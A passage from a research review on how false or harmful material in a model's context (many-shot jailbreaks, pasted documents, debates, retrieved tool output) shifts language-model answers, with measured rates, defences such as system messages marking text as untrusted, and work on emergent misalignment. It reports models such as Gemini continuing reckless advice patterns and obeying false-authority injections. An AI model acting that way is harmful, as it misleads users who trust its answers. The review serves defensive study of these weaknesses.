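Here a measures how strongly the model reacts to the vector. Positive steering should shift the curve to the left, so that fewer examples are needed, and negative steering should shift it to the right. In the worked example, steering that multiplied the prior odds by ten would lower the halfway point from 191 to about 85. A user of a chat service can't apply the vector, so steering is a laboratory tool here rather than another route for false answers.

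The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model tuned as an assistant, and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The example answers matched a persona that safety training normally suppresses: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist, or someone who believes life has no meaning. The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and used 29 steering strengths. They averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples and fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each set.

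They left out the results for a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and measured results averaged 0.98 over the five sets, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.96 for rotated sentiment labels on the same financial sentences that Agarwal and colleagues used, and the model needed considerably more examples there than for the personas. The equation did about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which took on a persona after only a few examples.

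The fits are impressive, but the researchers withheld steering strengths, not numbers of examples. A good score therefore shows that the equation can fill in a missing curve when fitted to the neighbouring ones, not that it can forecast a model's reaction to two thousand false answers from its reaction to twenty. The equation also describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts. It failed under very strong steering, when the answers drifted towards chance. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini.

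The rotated labels are also the only answers in the test that are wrong in the ordinary sense. "Yes, I would say that" is out of character for an assistant, but it isn't false the way "Sydney" is.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested how well a related Bayesian formula forecasts. They trained small models from scratch on artificial data, fitted several formulas to the first 5 per cent of each learning curve, and used them to predict the other 95 per cent. The Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for an S-shaped logistic curve and 0.114 for a variant of the power law. When they fitted the formulas to all the points, the errors lay between 0.027 and 0.028. Nearly any formula of this type will therefore fit a complete curve, so a good fit is weak evidence that models update in a Bayesian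 way.

The two Bayesian equations also give different predictions for long lists. In the version by Arora and colleagues, every example adds the same amount to the log odds, while in the version by Bigelow and colleagues, each further example adds less than the one before. Each equation fits its own paper's data well, so it is unclear whether the thousandth false answer has as much effect as the tenth.

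However, these studies agree with Anil and colleagues about the effect of safety training. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its tuning as an assistant. The tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior but left the model just as quick to pick it up from examples. In the worked example, safety training moves a model from the middle column to the right-hand one. Their results with artificial models suggest that this has a limit. Small amounts of further training mainly changed the prior, but enough of it also made the models worse at the unwanted task itself. Larger models needed more training before this happened.

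### Is it the examples or the length?

In all these equations, the model's behavior changes because of the content of the examples, so a long context of text unrelated to the false rule should leave the odds unchanged.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), however, found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that models' compliance with harmful requests followed the length of the context much more closely than the number of examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate length from number, they built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples that all had the same total length. The topic of the examples made little consistent difference, and harmless material could weaken a model's refusals as much as harmful material did, especially in the Llama models.

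Under some instructions, compliance rose early, at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. The equation of Bigelow and colleagues cannot produce this pattern, because as long as γ is positive, every additional consistent example must raise the probability.

Kim and colleagues think that long contexts weaken safety training regardless of what they contain. If so, the starting point, b, would rise as the context gets longer. An equation in which b depended on context length could describe both sets of results, but the rise would need a separate explanation, and the equation would lose much of its predictive power.

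The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Bigelow and colleagues used at most 128 short questions, probably a few thousand tokens, while the sharpest rise in the other study came at around 130,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones, and Kim and colleagues wonder whether the unfamiliarity of those new examples made them more effective. Kim and colleagues also tested one Llama 3.1 model before its tuning as an assistant, and harmful examples made it more compliant than harmless ones did. So the insensitivity to content seems to come at least partly from the tuning, and not from in-context learning as such.

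More importantly for false answers, the two studies measure different kinds of failure. To comply with a harmful request, a model only has to stop refusing, and many things could disrupt refusal. But to answer "Sydney", or to call a positive sentence "negative", it has to produce one particular wrong answer, and irrelevant text contains no information about which one. A long context might make a model less accurate in general, but it could not push the model far below chance on flipped labels unless the labels themselves had an effect. Kim and colleagues therefore give good reason to distrust the evidence account as a theory of jailbreaks, but a weaker reason to distrust it as a theory of false answers.

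A list of 200 capitals takes up only about 3,000 tokens, so if it changes a model's answers, context length is unlikely to be the main cause. Length could matter more if a user pasted in tens of thousands of pairs.

### Defences against long lists

The simplest defence is to shorten the context, but users don't want that. Changing the prompt before the model reads it is more practical. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this against an attack that used 205 examples and succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Putting demonstrations of refusal before the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54 per cent, which makes sense if they have to offset the attack's 205 examples. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2 per cent. They did not measure whether the warning made the model less useful, and they tested it on requests for deceptive content, so it may not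 protect against false facts equally well.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), whose second author also worked on the original study, challenges the earlier conclusion that training can only delay the effect. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were long runs of bad dialogues that ended in a proper reply. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal manner and its ability to learn from examples. The researchers combined this training with input cleaning, which strips from a user's text the special markers that normally separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

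The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two judges, rated appropriate after the longest attack. The longest attack used 28 examples in the third set and 48 in the others.

| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
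| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

On most of the test sets, fine-tuning also stopped additional examples from raising the probability of a bad reply, which Anil and colleagues had not managed. On the first set the probability still rose slowly, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples. For that set, their fine-tuning still only delays the failure, though for much longer.

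Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to their training data, which included attacks written to get around input cleaning. A simpler reason may be that their training data also included attacks as long as those in their tests. They trained on up to 65 bad dialogues and tested on up to 48, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to thirty. Ackerman and Panickssery could not check longer attacks because they limited the model's context to 8,192 tokens. Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models at up to 128,000 tokens, so it should be possible to test Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate of 256.

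The side effects were mild. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned a new task from examples just as well. Its average score on a standard test of conversation went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. In direct comparisons, though, the judges preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried steering as a defence, using it to mark pasted text as the user's rather than the model's. It either had no effect on the attack or disrupted both the attack and ordinary learning from examples.

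It is uncertain whether any of this would work against a list of wrong capitals. A developer can train a model never to insult people, whatever the context contains, but some unfamiliar answers in the context are correct, so the developer can't train the model to reject them all. The training against planted wrong answers by Nam and colleagues is closer to the problem, but it dealt with a wrong answer to the question being asked, not a long list of other errors.

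The measurements are also getting old. Nearly all the models named in these studies, from Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024 or earlier, and the most careful curves come from small open models. Meta reported that it had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, but Kim and colleagues still found it vulnerable. *When Context Misleads* covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives only one error rate per model, which is not enough to work out b, γ and α. Larger models have generally needed fewer examples, while additional safety training has raised the number needed, so the older results don't show whether the halfway point is now higher or lower.

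## Does it matter whether false material comes as examples, documents or arguments?

The growth curves cover only false answers given as examples. A user could also paste the 200 wrong capitals as an article, or argue for them one at a time. The most careful comparison of examples and documents used mostly bad advice rather than wrong facts, because it followed up on a discovery about fine-tuning.

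### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and others trained models on nearly the same code, presented as material for a security course. With that framing, the broad bad behavior largely disappeared. The models had apparently learned from the code's implied purpose as well as from the code itself.

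Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the meaning of the training examples and changed only their format, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as snippets of code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent. They also found that questions more similar to the training examples, as measured from the model's internal state before fine-tuning, tended to get more harmful answers afterwards.

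Li and colleagues think this counts against the popular explanation that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports that explanation with evidence from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing a "persona" component from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding the component to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. Both papers may be partly right, because several kinds of bad advice could share a component that other kinds of misalignment lack. Li and colleagues found that bad medical and bad financial advice change a model in much the same internal direction, but insecure code changes it in an unrelated one.

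The effect of fine-tuning is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the replies. After the researchers made the lengths similar, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again several times. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when its prompt contained something related to coding. So even when fine-tuning has caused the misalignment by changing the weights, the context affects how often it appears.

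Afonin and others (2026), in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, got a similar effect by putting narrow bad examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. They explain the effect as a conflict between safety training and the model's tendency to follow its context. They also found that instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that such prompts don't separate two possible causes. The prompts consist of questions with bad answers and end with a space for the assistant's next answer, so the model is both reading harmful text and being asked to write more of it.

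### The same answers in two forms

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues presented the same eight pieces of reckless financial advice, taken from a public dataset, in two ways. In one prompt, each piece was the assistant's reply to a user's question, and the prompt ended where the next reply would go. In the other, the pieces appeared word for word as excerpts from documents, without the questions.

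They then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 broad questions, most of them unrelated to money. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 and still made sense. They repeated the test with ten separate sets of eight replies, then did the same with reckless advice about extreme sports.

After the demonstrations, 30.6 per cent of Gemini's replies were misaligned for finance and 32.3 per cent for sports, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 per cent after the documents. The gap appeared in all ten sets for both subjects. When a user felt isolated after moving abroad, for example, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home after the demonstrations. After the documents, it said the feeling was normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

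The difference remained when Liu and colleagues counted only the 35 of the 64 questions with no link to money or physical danger, which left out those where Gemini might simply have been giving more advice of the same kind. The rates were 28.6 and 31.4 per cent after demonstrations, against 1.1 and 1.4 per cent after documents. The gap appeared on 21 of the 35 questions for finance and 22 for sports. People who rated 320 of the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them found much the same difference, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

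The researchers also tried common false beliefs in place of harmful advice, which is closer to feeding a model wrong capitals. The gap was 16.4 points, or slightly less in the paper's detailed counts. They used only one set of eight examples for this test, so it is weaker evidence. They also measured misaligned replies to broad questions rather than further factual mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether a model that has read false capitals would also get chemistry wrong.

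Still, the spread is surprising because in the jailbreak study by Anil and colleagues, examples from one topic did not work on another. But they asked for things that safety training teaches a model to refuse, whereas most of the broad questions here were harmless, and a model can answer those badly without first overcoming a refusal.

### An invitation to continue

Unlike demonstrations, documents have no questions, come under a heading and don't end with a space for a reply. Because the two differ in several ways at once, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice to Gemini in other forms too.

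| How the same advice appeared | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with a space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents, with or without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as reports of other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A record of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same record, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
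| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect by itself. A record of an assistant's replies also had little effect, so the model does not simply imitate whatever it seems to have done before. The rate rose when there was a sign that the advice was a pattern to continue. With an explicit request, even documents produced a high rate, the highest in the table.

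Liu and colleagues tested whether asking a model to continue in the same way as the documents could, by itself, make it reckless. They tried all four combinations of documents with harmful or sensible advice and prompts with or without that request. Each piece of sensible advice differed in length from its harmful counterpart by at most two words. The table gives the rates of misaligned replies to the 35 unrelated questions.

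| Content of the documents | Request to continue | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Sensible | No | 0% | 0% |
| Sensible | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The combined effect of harmful advice and a request to continue is the increase that the request causes with harmful advice, minus the increase it causes with sensible advice. This is 54.3 points for finance, or (54.3 − 0) − (0 − 0), and 52.9 points for sports. Neither the harmful advice nor the request was enough on its own. In an earlier version of the test with false beliefs, the combined effect was 32 points.

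Examples may not be necessary. When the researchers described a reckless character but gave no examples, Gemini's rate of misaligned replies was 68.8 per cent for finance and 42.2 per cent for sports. Eight examples may therefore work mainly as an indirect description of how the assistant should behave.

### Who seems to have written it

A third experiment tested whether it matters where harmful answers appear to come from. When an assistant searches the web, it receives the pages as tool output, which software marks differently from the assistant's own earlier replies. Liu and colleagues put the same harmful answers in either the assistant's earlier replies or tool outputs, with and without a request to continue the pattern. They tested Gemini and Grok 4.1, a model from xAI, with 105 replies for each combination.

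| Model and subject | Assistant's replies, no request | Assistant's replies, request | Tool outputs, no request | Tool outputs, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini continued the pattern regardless of its source. Grok mostly continued it only when it seemed to come from the assistant itself, and in one tool example it explicitly declined to continue. The difference between the two kinds of history is large in Grok, but the questions fall into only seven families, and the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

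The percentages are probably too low, at least for Gemini. In a small sample that deliberately included difficult cases, a human rater judged that all 11 of Gemini's replies after a request were misaligned, while Claude had flagged only two of them. The same rater found nothing wrong with five of Grok's replies after tool outputs.

If this holds more widely, a page of wrong capital cities that an assistant finds by searching could affect two products quite differently, though the page would also have to include something that the model treated as a request to continue. Liu and colleagues tested this with a search system that picked passages from a collection, half of which gave harmful advice. When the prompt presented the passages as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to questions on the same subject 1.0 per cent of the time for finance and 2.6 per cent for sports. When the prompt instead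 included an instruction to follow the behavior in the same passages, the rates were 18.8 and 54.5 per cent. In the finance test, the effect spread very little to unrelated questions, and what did spread could have been chance.

### Resistant models and a simple defence

Many models show little or none of this. After ordinary demonstrations, Grok gave misaligned replies 10.9 per cent of the time for finance, well below Gemini's rate, and 12.5 per cent of the time for false beliefs. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 6.2 per cent for false beliefs but showed almost no gap for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies after either demonstrations or documents.

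These last results come from a screening test with 16 questions and 32 replies per condition. A model that gave an unacceptable reply one time in twenty would have about a one in five chance of giving 32 acceptable ones, so the test could have missed a small effect. Claude also scored its own replies. But the test was large enough to detect the effect in Gemini, which reached 40.6 per cent, so these models are much less susceptible. Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap with up to 128 examples, mostly because they refused to answer or stopped making sense.

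For Gemini, a fixed system message was enough to stop the effect. Liu and colleagues built two attacks into the user's message. One directly asked the model to continue the harmful pattern, and the other falsely claimed special authority for it. Without a system message, between 40.0 and 56.2 per cent of replies were misaligned, depending on the attack and the subject. When the researchers added a system message that described the material as untrusted evidence and left the user's message unchanged, misaligned replies fell to 0 out of 105 in each of the four combinations of attack and subject.

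In a separate check with the defence in place, Gemini found a code that appeared only inside the untrusted text in all 64 attempts. This matters because a defence that made the model ignore the text altogether would be of little use. Anil and colleagues had similar success with written warnings around a jailbreak.

It is less clear why the defence works. The system message told Gemini where the text came from and also ranked above the user's message, and the experiment did not separate these two effects. When the untrusted text had markers around it but there was no system message, the false-authority attack succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time for finance and 13.3 per cent for sports, compared with 40.0 and 56.2 per cent without markers. Labelling the text may therefore help somewhat even when the label has no special authority. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who adjust their text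 to get around the defence, and they don't claim that it would stop them.

### Misalignment or obedience?

Liu and colleagues concede that plain instruction following could explain the results of their crossed design. A model that follows instructions will give reckless answers when asked to continue reckless ones, and sensible answers when asked to continue sensible ones. This would produce the pattern in the table without any change in the model's values.

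This explanation is convincing where the prompt contained an explicit request. The prompts in the main comparison contained none, but eight answers followed by a space for a ninth hint fairly strongly at one. The same difficulty came up with flipped labels. Gemini had no obvious way to tell whether the pattern was "give reckless financial tips" or "be reckless".

The researchers also looked for a cause inside a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction in its internal state that was associated with the combination of harmful content and a request to continue. But moving the state along that direction did not produce the misaligned behavior, and moving it the other way reduced the behavior only slightly and unevenly, so they make no claim about the mechanism.

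I think the difference between obedience and misalignment matters more here for the remedy than for the person asking the question. Someone who really has moved abroad gets the same bad advice either way. But if the model is following an implied instruction, telling it clearly that the text is not an instruction should work, as it did in Gemini.

### Debates and books

Examples give the model a pattern, documents give it claims, and arguments give it reasons. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them a task that filled the context with text, and then asked the same questions again. In this study, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives. They also gave the models small practical tasks in which each available action implied an opinion.

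There were four kinds of task in between:

- In a debate, two models from different companies argued opposite sides, for up to ten rounds, about moral dilemmas and about requests that one model would answer and the other refuse.
- In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's mind with a particular technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy.
- In reading, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political author, such as Edmund Burke or Karl Marx, and summarised them.
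- In research, it looked for material about the same works on the web and summarised that.

After reading or doing research, the models answered survey questions about political issues such as gun control. The table shows how often their answers and actions changed.

| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions | Research: answers | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
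| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

GPT-5 changed even more under persuasion. After a partner argued from facts, 72.7 per cent of its answers were different. Its answers changed early in these conversations, while its actions kept changing as the conversations got longer.

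The two columns don't measure the same thing, because the debates were about dilemmas and borderline requests, while the reading was followed by political questions. They therefore don't show that arguments affect GPT-5 four times as much as reading does. Some of GPT-5's changes could also be towards caution, and so not necessarily for the worse. Claude often refused the borderline requests, and Geng and colleagues note that this tended to persuade its partner that the request might be harmful.

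### How much of the change is chance?

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has happened in between, and Geng and colleagues do not report a control in which the models just answered twice. For reading, they tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero. Because a share can't be negative, a model that changed its answers at random would also pass, given enough questions. The debates are especially vulnerable to this problem because the researchers chose requests on which two models disagreed. The arguments for each answer are likely to be closely balanced on such requests, so a model might answer differently the second time anyway.

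After research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its political answers, so random variation in those answers must be small, and most of the 13.5 per cent change after reading is probably real. (That 13.5 per cent may be too high, because the results for the 14 individual works average about 10.4 per cent.) Gemini changed 9.5 per cent of its answers after research and 13.0 per cent after reading, and much of both changes could be chance.

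Grok provides the best evidence that reading has an effect. Its average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved 45 to 56 points after four of the conservative works, but hardly more than one point after any of the progressive ones. Random variation would not depend on the author's politics. The models mostly gave progressive answers at the start, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

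Geng and colleagues then tested which parts of the books caused the changes. They blanked out up to 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question, and the changes mostly persisted. They conclude that a book's general framing matters more than specific information. However, when they gave Grok only the related sentences from the conservative works, as few as ten changed 76.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 90 per cent for the full text. A simpler explanation is that the books state the author's position repeatedly, so either the selected sentences or the rest is enough to convey it.

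The actions are harder to interpret. In debates, GPT-5's actions changed less often than its answers, while Claude's actions changed more often than its answers. These are overall percentages, so we can't tell from them whether a model changed its answer and its action on the same issue. For GPT-5 and Gemini, actions changed almost as often after research as after reading, as we would expect if much of the change were random.

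Some of the actions are also doubtful evidence of an opinion. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and turned away an applicant whose documents were missing. The model judging the actions counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, though an official with no view on immigration might do the same. So the study gives fairly good evidence that a long text can change what some models say about politics, but much weaker evidence that it changes how they act.

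### Reasons and mere pressure

A model should change its answer in response to good evidence, but not to mere repetition. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, tried to measure this distinction, though for the user's beliefs rather than the model's. They built 2,400 series of conversations in which a simulated user's opinions develop over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user receives new evidence, and in others the conversation only pushes the user towards a different view. After each session, the tested model estimates what the user now believes.

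One measure is the share of evidence sessions after which the model noticeably revised its estimate, minus the same share for sessions with no new evidence. A score of +1 would mean that the model revised its estimate after every session with new evidence and never after the others. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63, GPT-4o +0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B +0.19. All the models distinguished evidence from pressure to some extent, and the larger Llama did so better than the smaller one.

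Myakala and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that models which follow real changes of opinion well are bad at resisting drift. That conclusion depends on a second measure, which compares the direction of the model's revision with the direction of the user's actual change in sessions without new evidence. If the user's belief did not change, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model did. If it changed slightly, a model that followed the change gets a lower score than one that missed it. The trade-off may therefore come partly from the formula.

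The paper also claims that models nudge users towards new opinions. Its experiment can't show this, because the conversations were already written and the models only estimated the user's views. The models tested were also older, so the results are little evidence of whether a current assistant would keep answering that Canberra is Australia's capital under pressure.

### What the number of examples leaves out

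Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples for Gemini, and the results look quite unlike the growth curves.

| Number of items | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, demonstrations | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Financial advice, documents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False beliefs, demonstrations | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 12.7% |
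| False beliefs, documents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

Two demonstrations of reckless advice had a large effect, while 64 documents had none. More demonstrations made the effect weaker, and Gemini refused more often as the context got longer. This test used a single set of material, so the decline might be due to the particular examples the researchers added rather than their number. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a longer list always has more effect.

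One way to interpret the difference between the rows is to use the equation from Bigelow and colleagues, in which γ is the strength of the evidence. A reckless answer in a demonstration is evidence about how this assistant behaves, but in a document it is evidence only about what somebody once wrote. As evidence about how the assistant should reply, documents would then have a γ close to zero, and no number of them would have much effect. An explicit request to continue would make the documents evidence about the assistant again. The experiments behind the equation all used the same form of presentation, and nobody has tested this interpretation by fitting the equation to each form separately. The equation also can't produce the decline in the first row.

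When a list of 200 questions about capitals with false answers, such as Sydney for Australia, ends with an unanswered question, it prompts the model to continue the pattern, so the number of pairs should matter. If an article states the same 200 false answers as facts, the model can compare them with what it learned in training. The article might still mislead the model about Australia, as misleading contexts do in other tests, but there is less reason to expect errors on unrelated questions. How well an argument for Sydney worked would probably depend more on the quality of its reasons than on how often it repeated the name, though the debate experiments used questions with no agreed answer, unlike questions about capitals.

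No experiment has presented the same false facts to the same model as examples, documents and arguments. In the clearest comparison, between examples and documents, the format made a large difference in Gemini, a smaller one in Grok and none in three other recent models. Format therefore explains why the same words can have a strong effect in one prompt and none in another, but how much it matters depends on how the developer trained the model.

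## Is learning from the context the same as being trained?

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, but Agarwal and colleagues suggested that a model can do something like training within its context. Other researchers mean this almost literally, proposing that a model that reads worked examples runs a learning procedure on them while calculating its answer. If they are right, someone who pastes a list of 200 wrong capital cities into a chat is in a sense training the model, at least while the list remains in the context.

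### One step of training, calculated in two ways

The learning procedure in question is gradient descent, the method by which a model's weights were originally trained. Each step changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on some examples. The learning rate, written η (eta), controls the size of the change.

A proof that attention can produce the result of such a step comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They worked with a much simpler task than language, which is to predict a number y by multiplying another number x by a weight W. (In general x and y can be lists of numbers, and W a table of them.) For N examples, the loss and the change that one step makes to the weight are:

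L(W) = (1/2N) · Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

In a small invented example, suppose that W starts at 1, so the model's prior is y = x. Two false examples, (1, −1) and (2, −2), follow the opposite rule, y = −x. The model must predict y when x is 3. The prior gives 3 and the false rule gives −3.

With a learning rate of 0.3, gradient descent goes like this:

1. At W = 1, the errors on the two examples are 1 − (−1) = 2 and 2 − (−2) = 4.
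2. Multiplying each error by its x and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10.
3. The change in the weight is −(0.3 / 2) × 10 = −1.5, so the new weight is −0.5.
4. The new answer for x = 3 is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5.

One step has moved the answer three quarters of the way from the prior to the false rule.

An attention layer can reach −1.5 without changing W. Attention assigns a key and a value to each example, and a query to the item that needs an answer. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, multiplies each value by its score, and adds the results. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the keys and the query are the x's, and each example's value is the starting weight's error on that example.

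| Example | Key (x) | Value (1·x − y) | Score (key × 3) | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| x = 2, y = −2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The layer multiplies the total, 30, by η/N, which is 0.15, to get 4.5. The question enters the layer with its prior answer, 3, reversed in sign to −3 and put in the place where y would be. Adding 4.5 to −3 gives 1.5, and reversing the sign gives −1.5, the same as before.

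The two methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a new weight and then applies it to the question. Attention multiplies the examples by the question first, so it gets the answer that the new weight of −0.5 would have given without ever producing that weight. The starting weight is one of the layer's fixed settings and stays at 1. If someone removes the two examples and asks again, the answer is 3.

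Von Oswald and colleagues also checked whether training produces these settings on its own. They trained a single attention layer on a long series of random problems of this kind, each with ten examples. The trained layer's weights visibly matched the construction, apart from a difference in scale. The layer also did as well as gradient descent on numbers outside its training range, and got worse where gradient descent got worse. Stacks of several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps, and matched a variant that also adjusts the x's along the way.

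This attention is simpler than the kind in most language models because it leaves out softmax, which turns the scores into shares that add up to one. In tests by von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax layer could not match gradient descent, although a second attention head can roughly cancel the difference. The construction also needs each x and its y in the same token, whereas in ordinary text a question comes before its answer. When they put x and y in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to copy each y next to its x in the first layer and take the gradient step in the second. They connect this copying to the induction heads mentioned earlier. They expect their account to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

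### An exact rewriting

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result, which works with softmax and with any text. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a small network, which first multiplies it by a table of weights, W. Other tokens can influence this network only through the attention output.

Let a be the attention output for the current token when the false list is absent, and a + d the output when it is present, so that d is the effect of the list. With the list, the network calculates W·(a + d). It would get the same result without the list if its weights were W + ΔW, as long as ΔW·a = W·d. Many changes satisfy this condition, and the smallest is:

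ΔW = (W·d)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a, and aᵀ is a written as a row. The result is a table in which every row is a multiple of aᵀ. This is a rank-1 matrix, the most restricted kind of change apart from no change.

If a = (1, 2) and the list turns it into (3, 1), then d = (2, −1). If W is the table that leaves its input unchanged, then ‖a‖² is 5 and ΔW has the rows (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4). Multiplying this ΔW by (1, 2) gives (2, −1), which is the effect of the list. But for a second question whose attention output is (2, −1), the same ΔW gives (0, 0). The list may well affect the second question too, and reproducing that effect would take a different ΔW.

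In real transformers, part of each block's input also bypasses the network. Dherin and colleagues handle this by changing a second set of parameters, the biases, by d. With both changes, the result holds for a whole stack of blocks. In a ten-layer model, the outputs of the normal and rewritten calculations differed by about one millionth, which is rounding error.

The rewriting is therefore exact for one token, with one context, in one pass through the model. It doesn't show that the model has learned anything, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model. An untrained model would get nothing useful from a list of 200 capitals, true or false, but one could still write the list's effect as a change to the model's weights.

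Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes that accumulate as the model reads each token as a form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be described this way, so the description alone is not evidence of learning. Their more informative test compared the implied changes with those from real fine-tuning on number problems like those above. The two pointed in similar directions and reduced the error in similar ways. They also prove that, for a very simplified kind of attention, well-chosen weights make the two identical. Neither result shows that a language model treats a list of capitals this way.

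### The change disappears with the text

ΔW is "implicit" because the computer never calculates it. It describes a different calculation that would have given the same output. ΔW depends on d, the effect of the text, so when the list isn't in the context, both are zero. The implied change therefore can't affect other users or later chats.

The same kind of change lasts when someone writes it into the weights. Dherin and colleagues point out that earlier researchers edited facts in language models by adding rank-1 changes to the same type of layer. Those edits remain after the conversation ends because they were saved.

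One can also save the effect of a context as an approximate change to the weights, at least in a very small model. Since each question needs its own ΔW, Dherin and colleagues calculated the changes for up to 100 sample questions and then found the single fixed change that fitted them best. In a one-layer model, this fixed change worked about as well on new questions as on the sample once the sample was large enough. But this takes a separate program to calculate and store the change, and pasting text into a chat doesn't start such a program.

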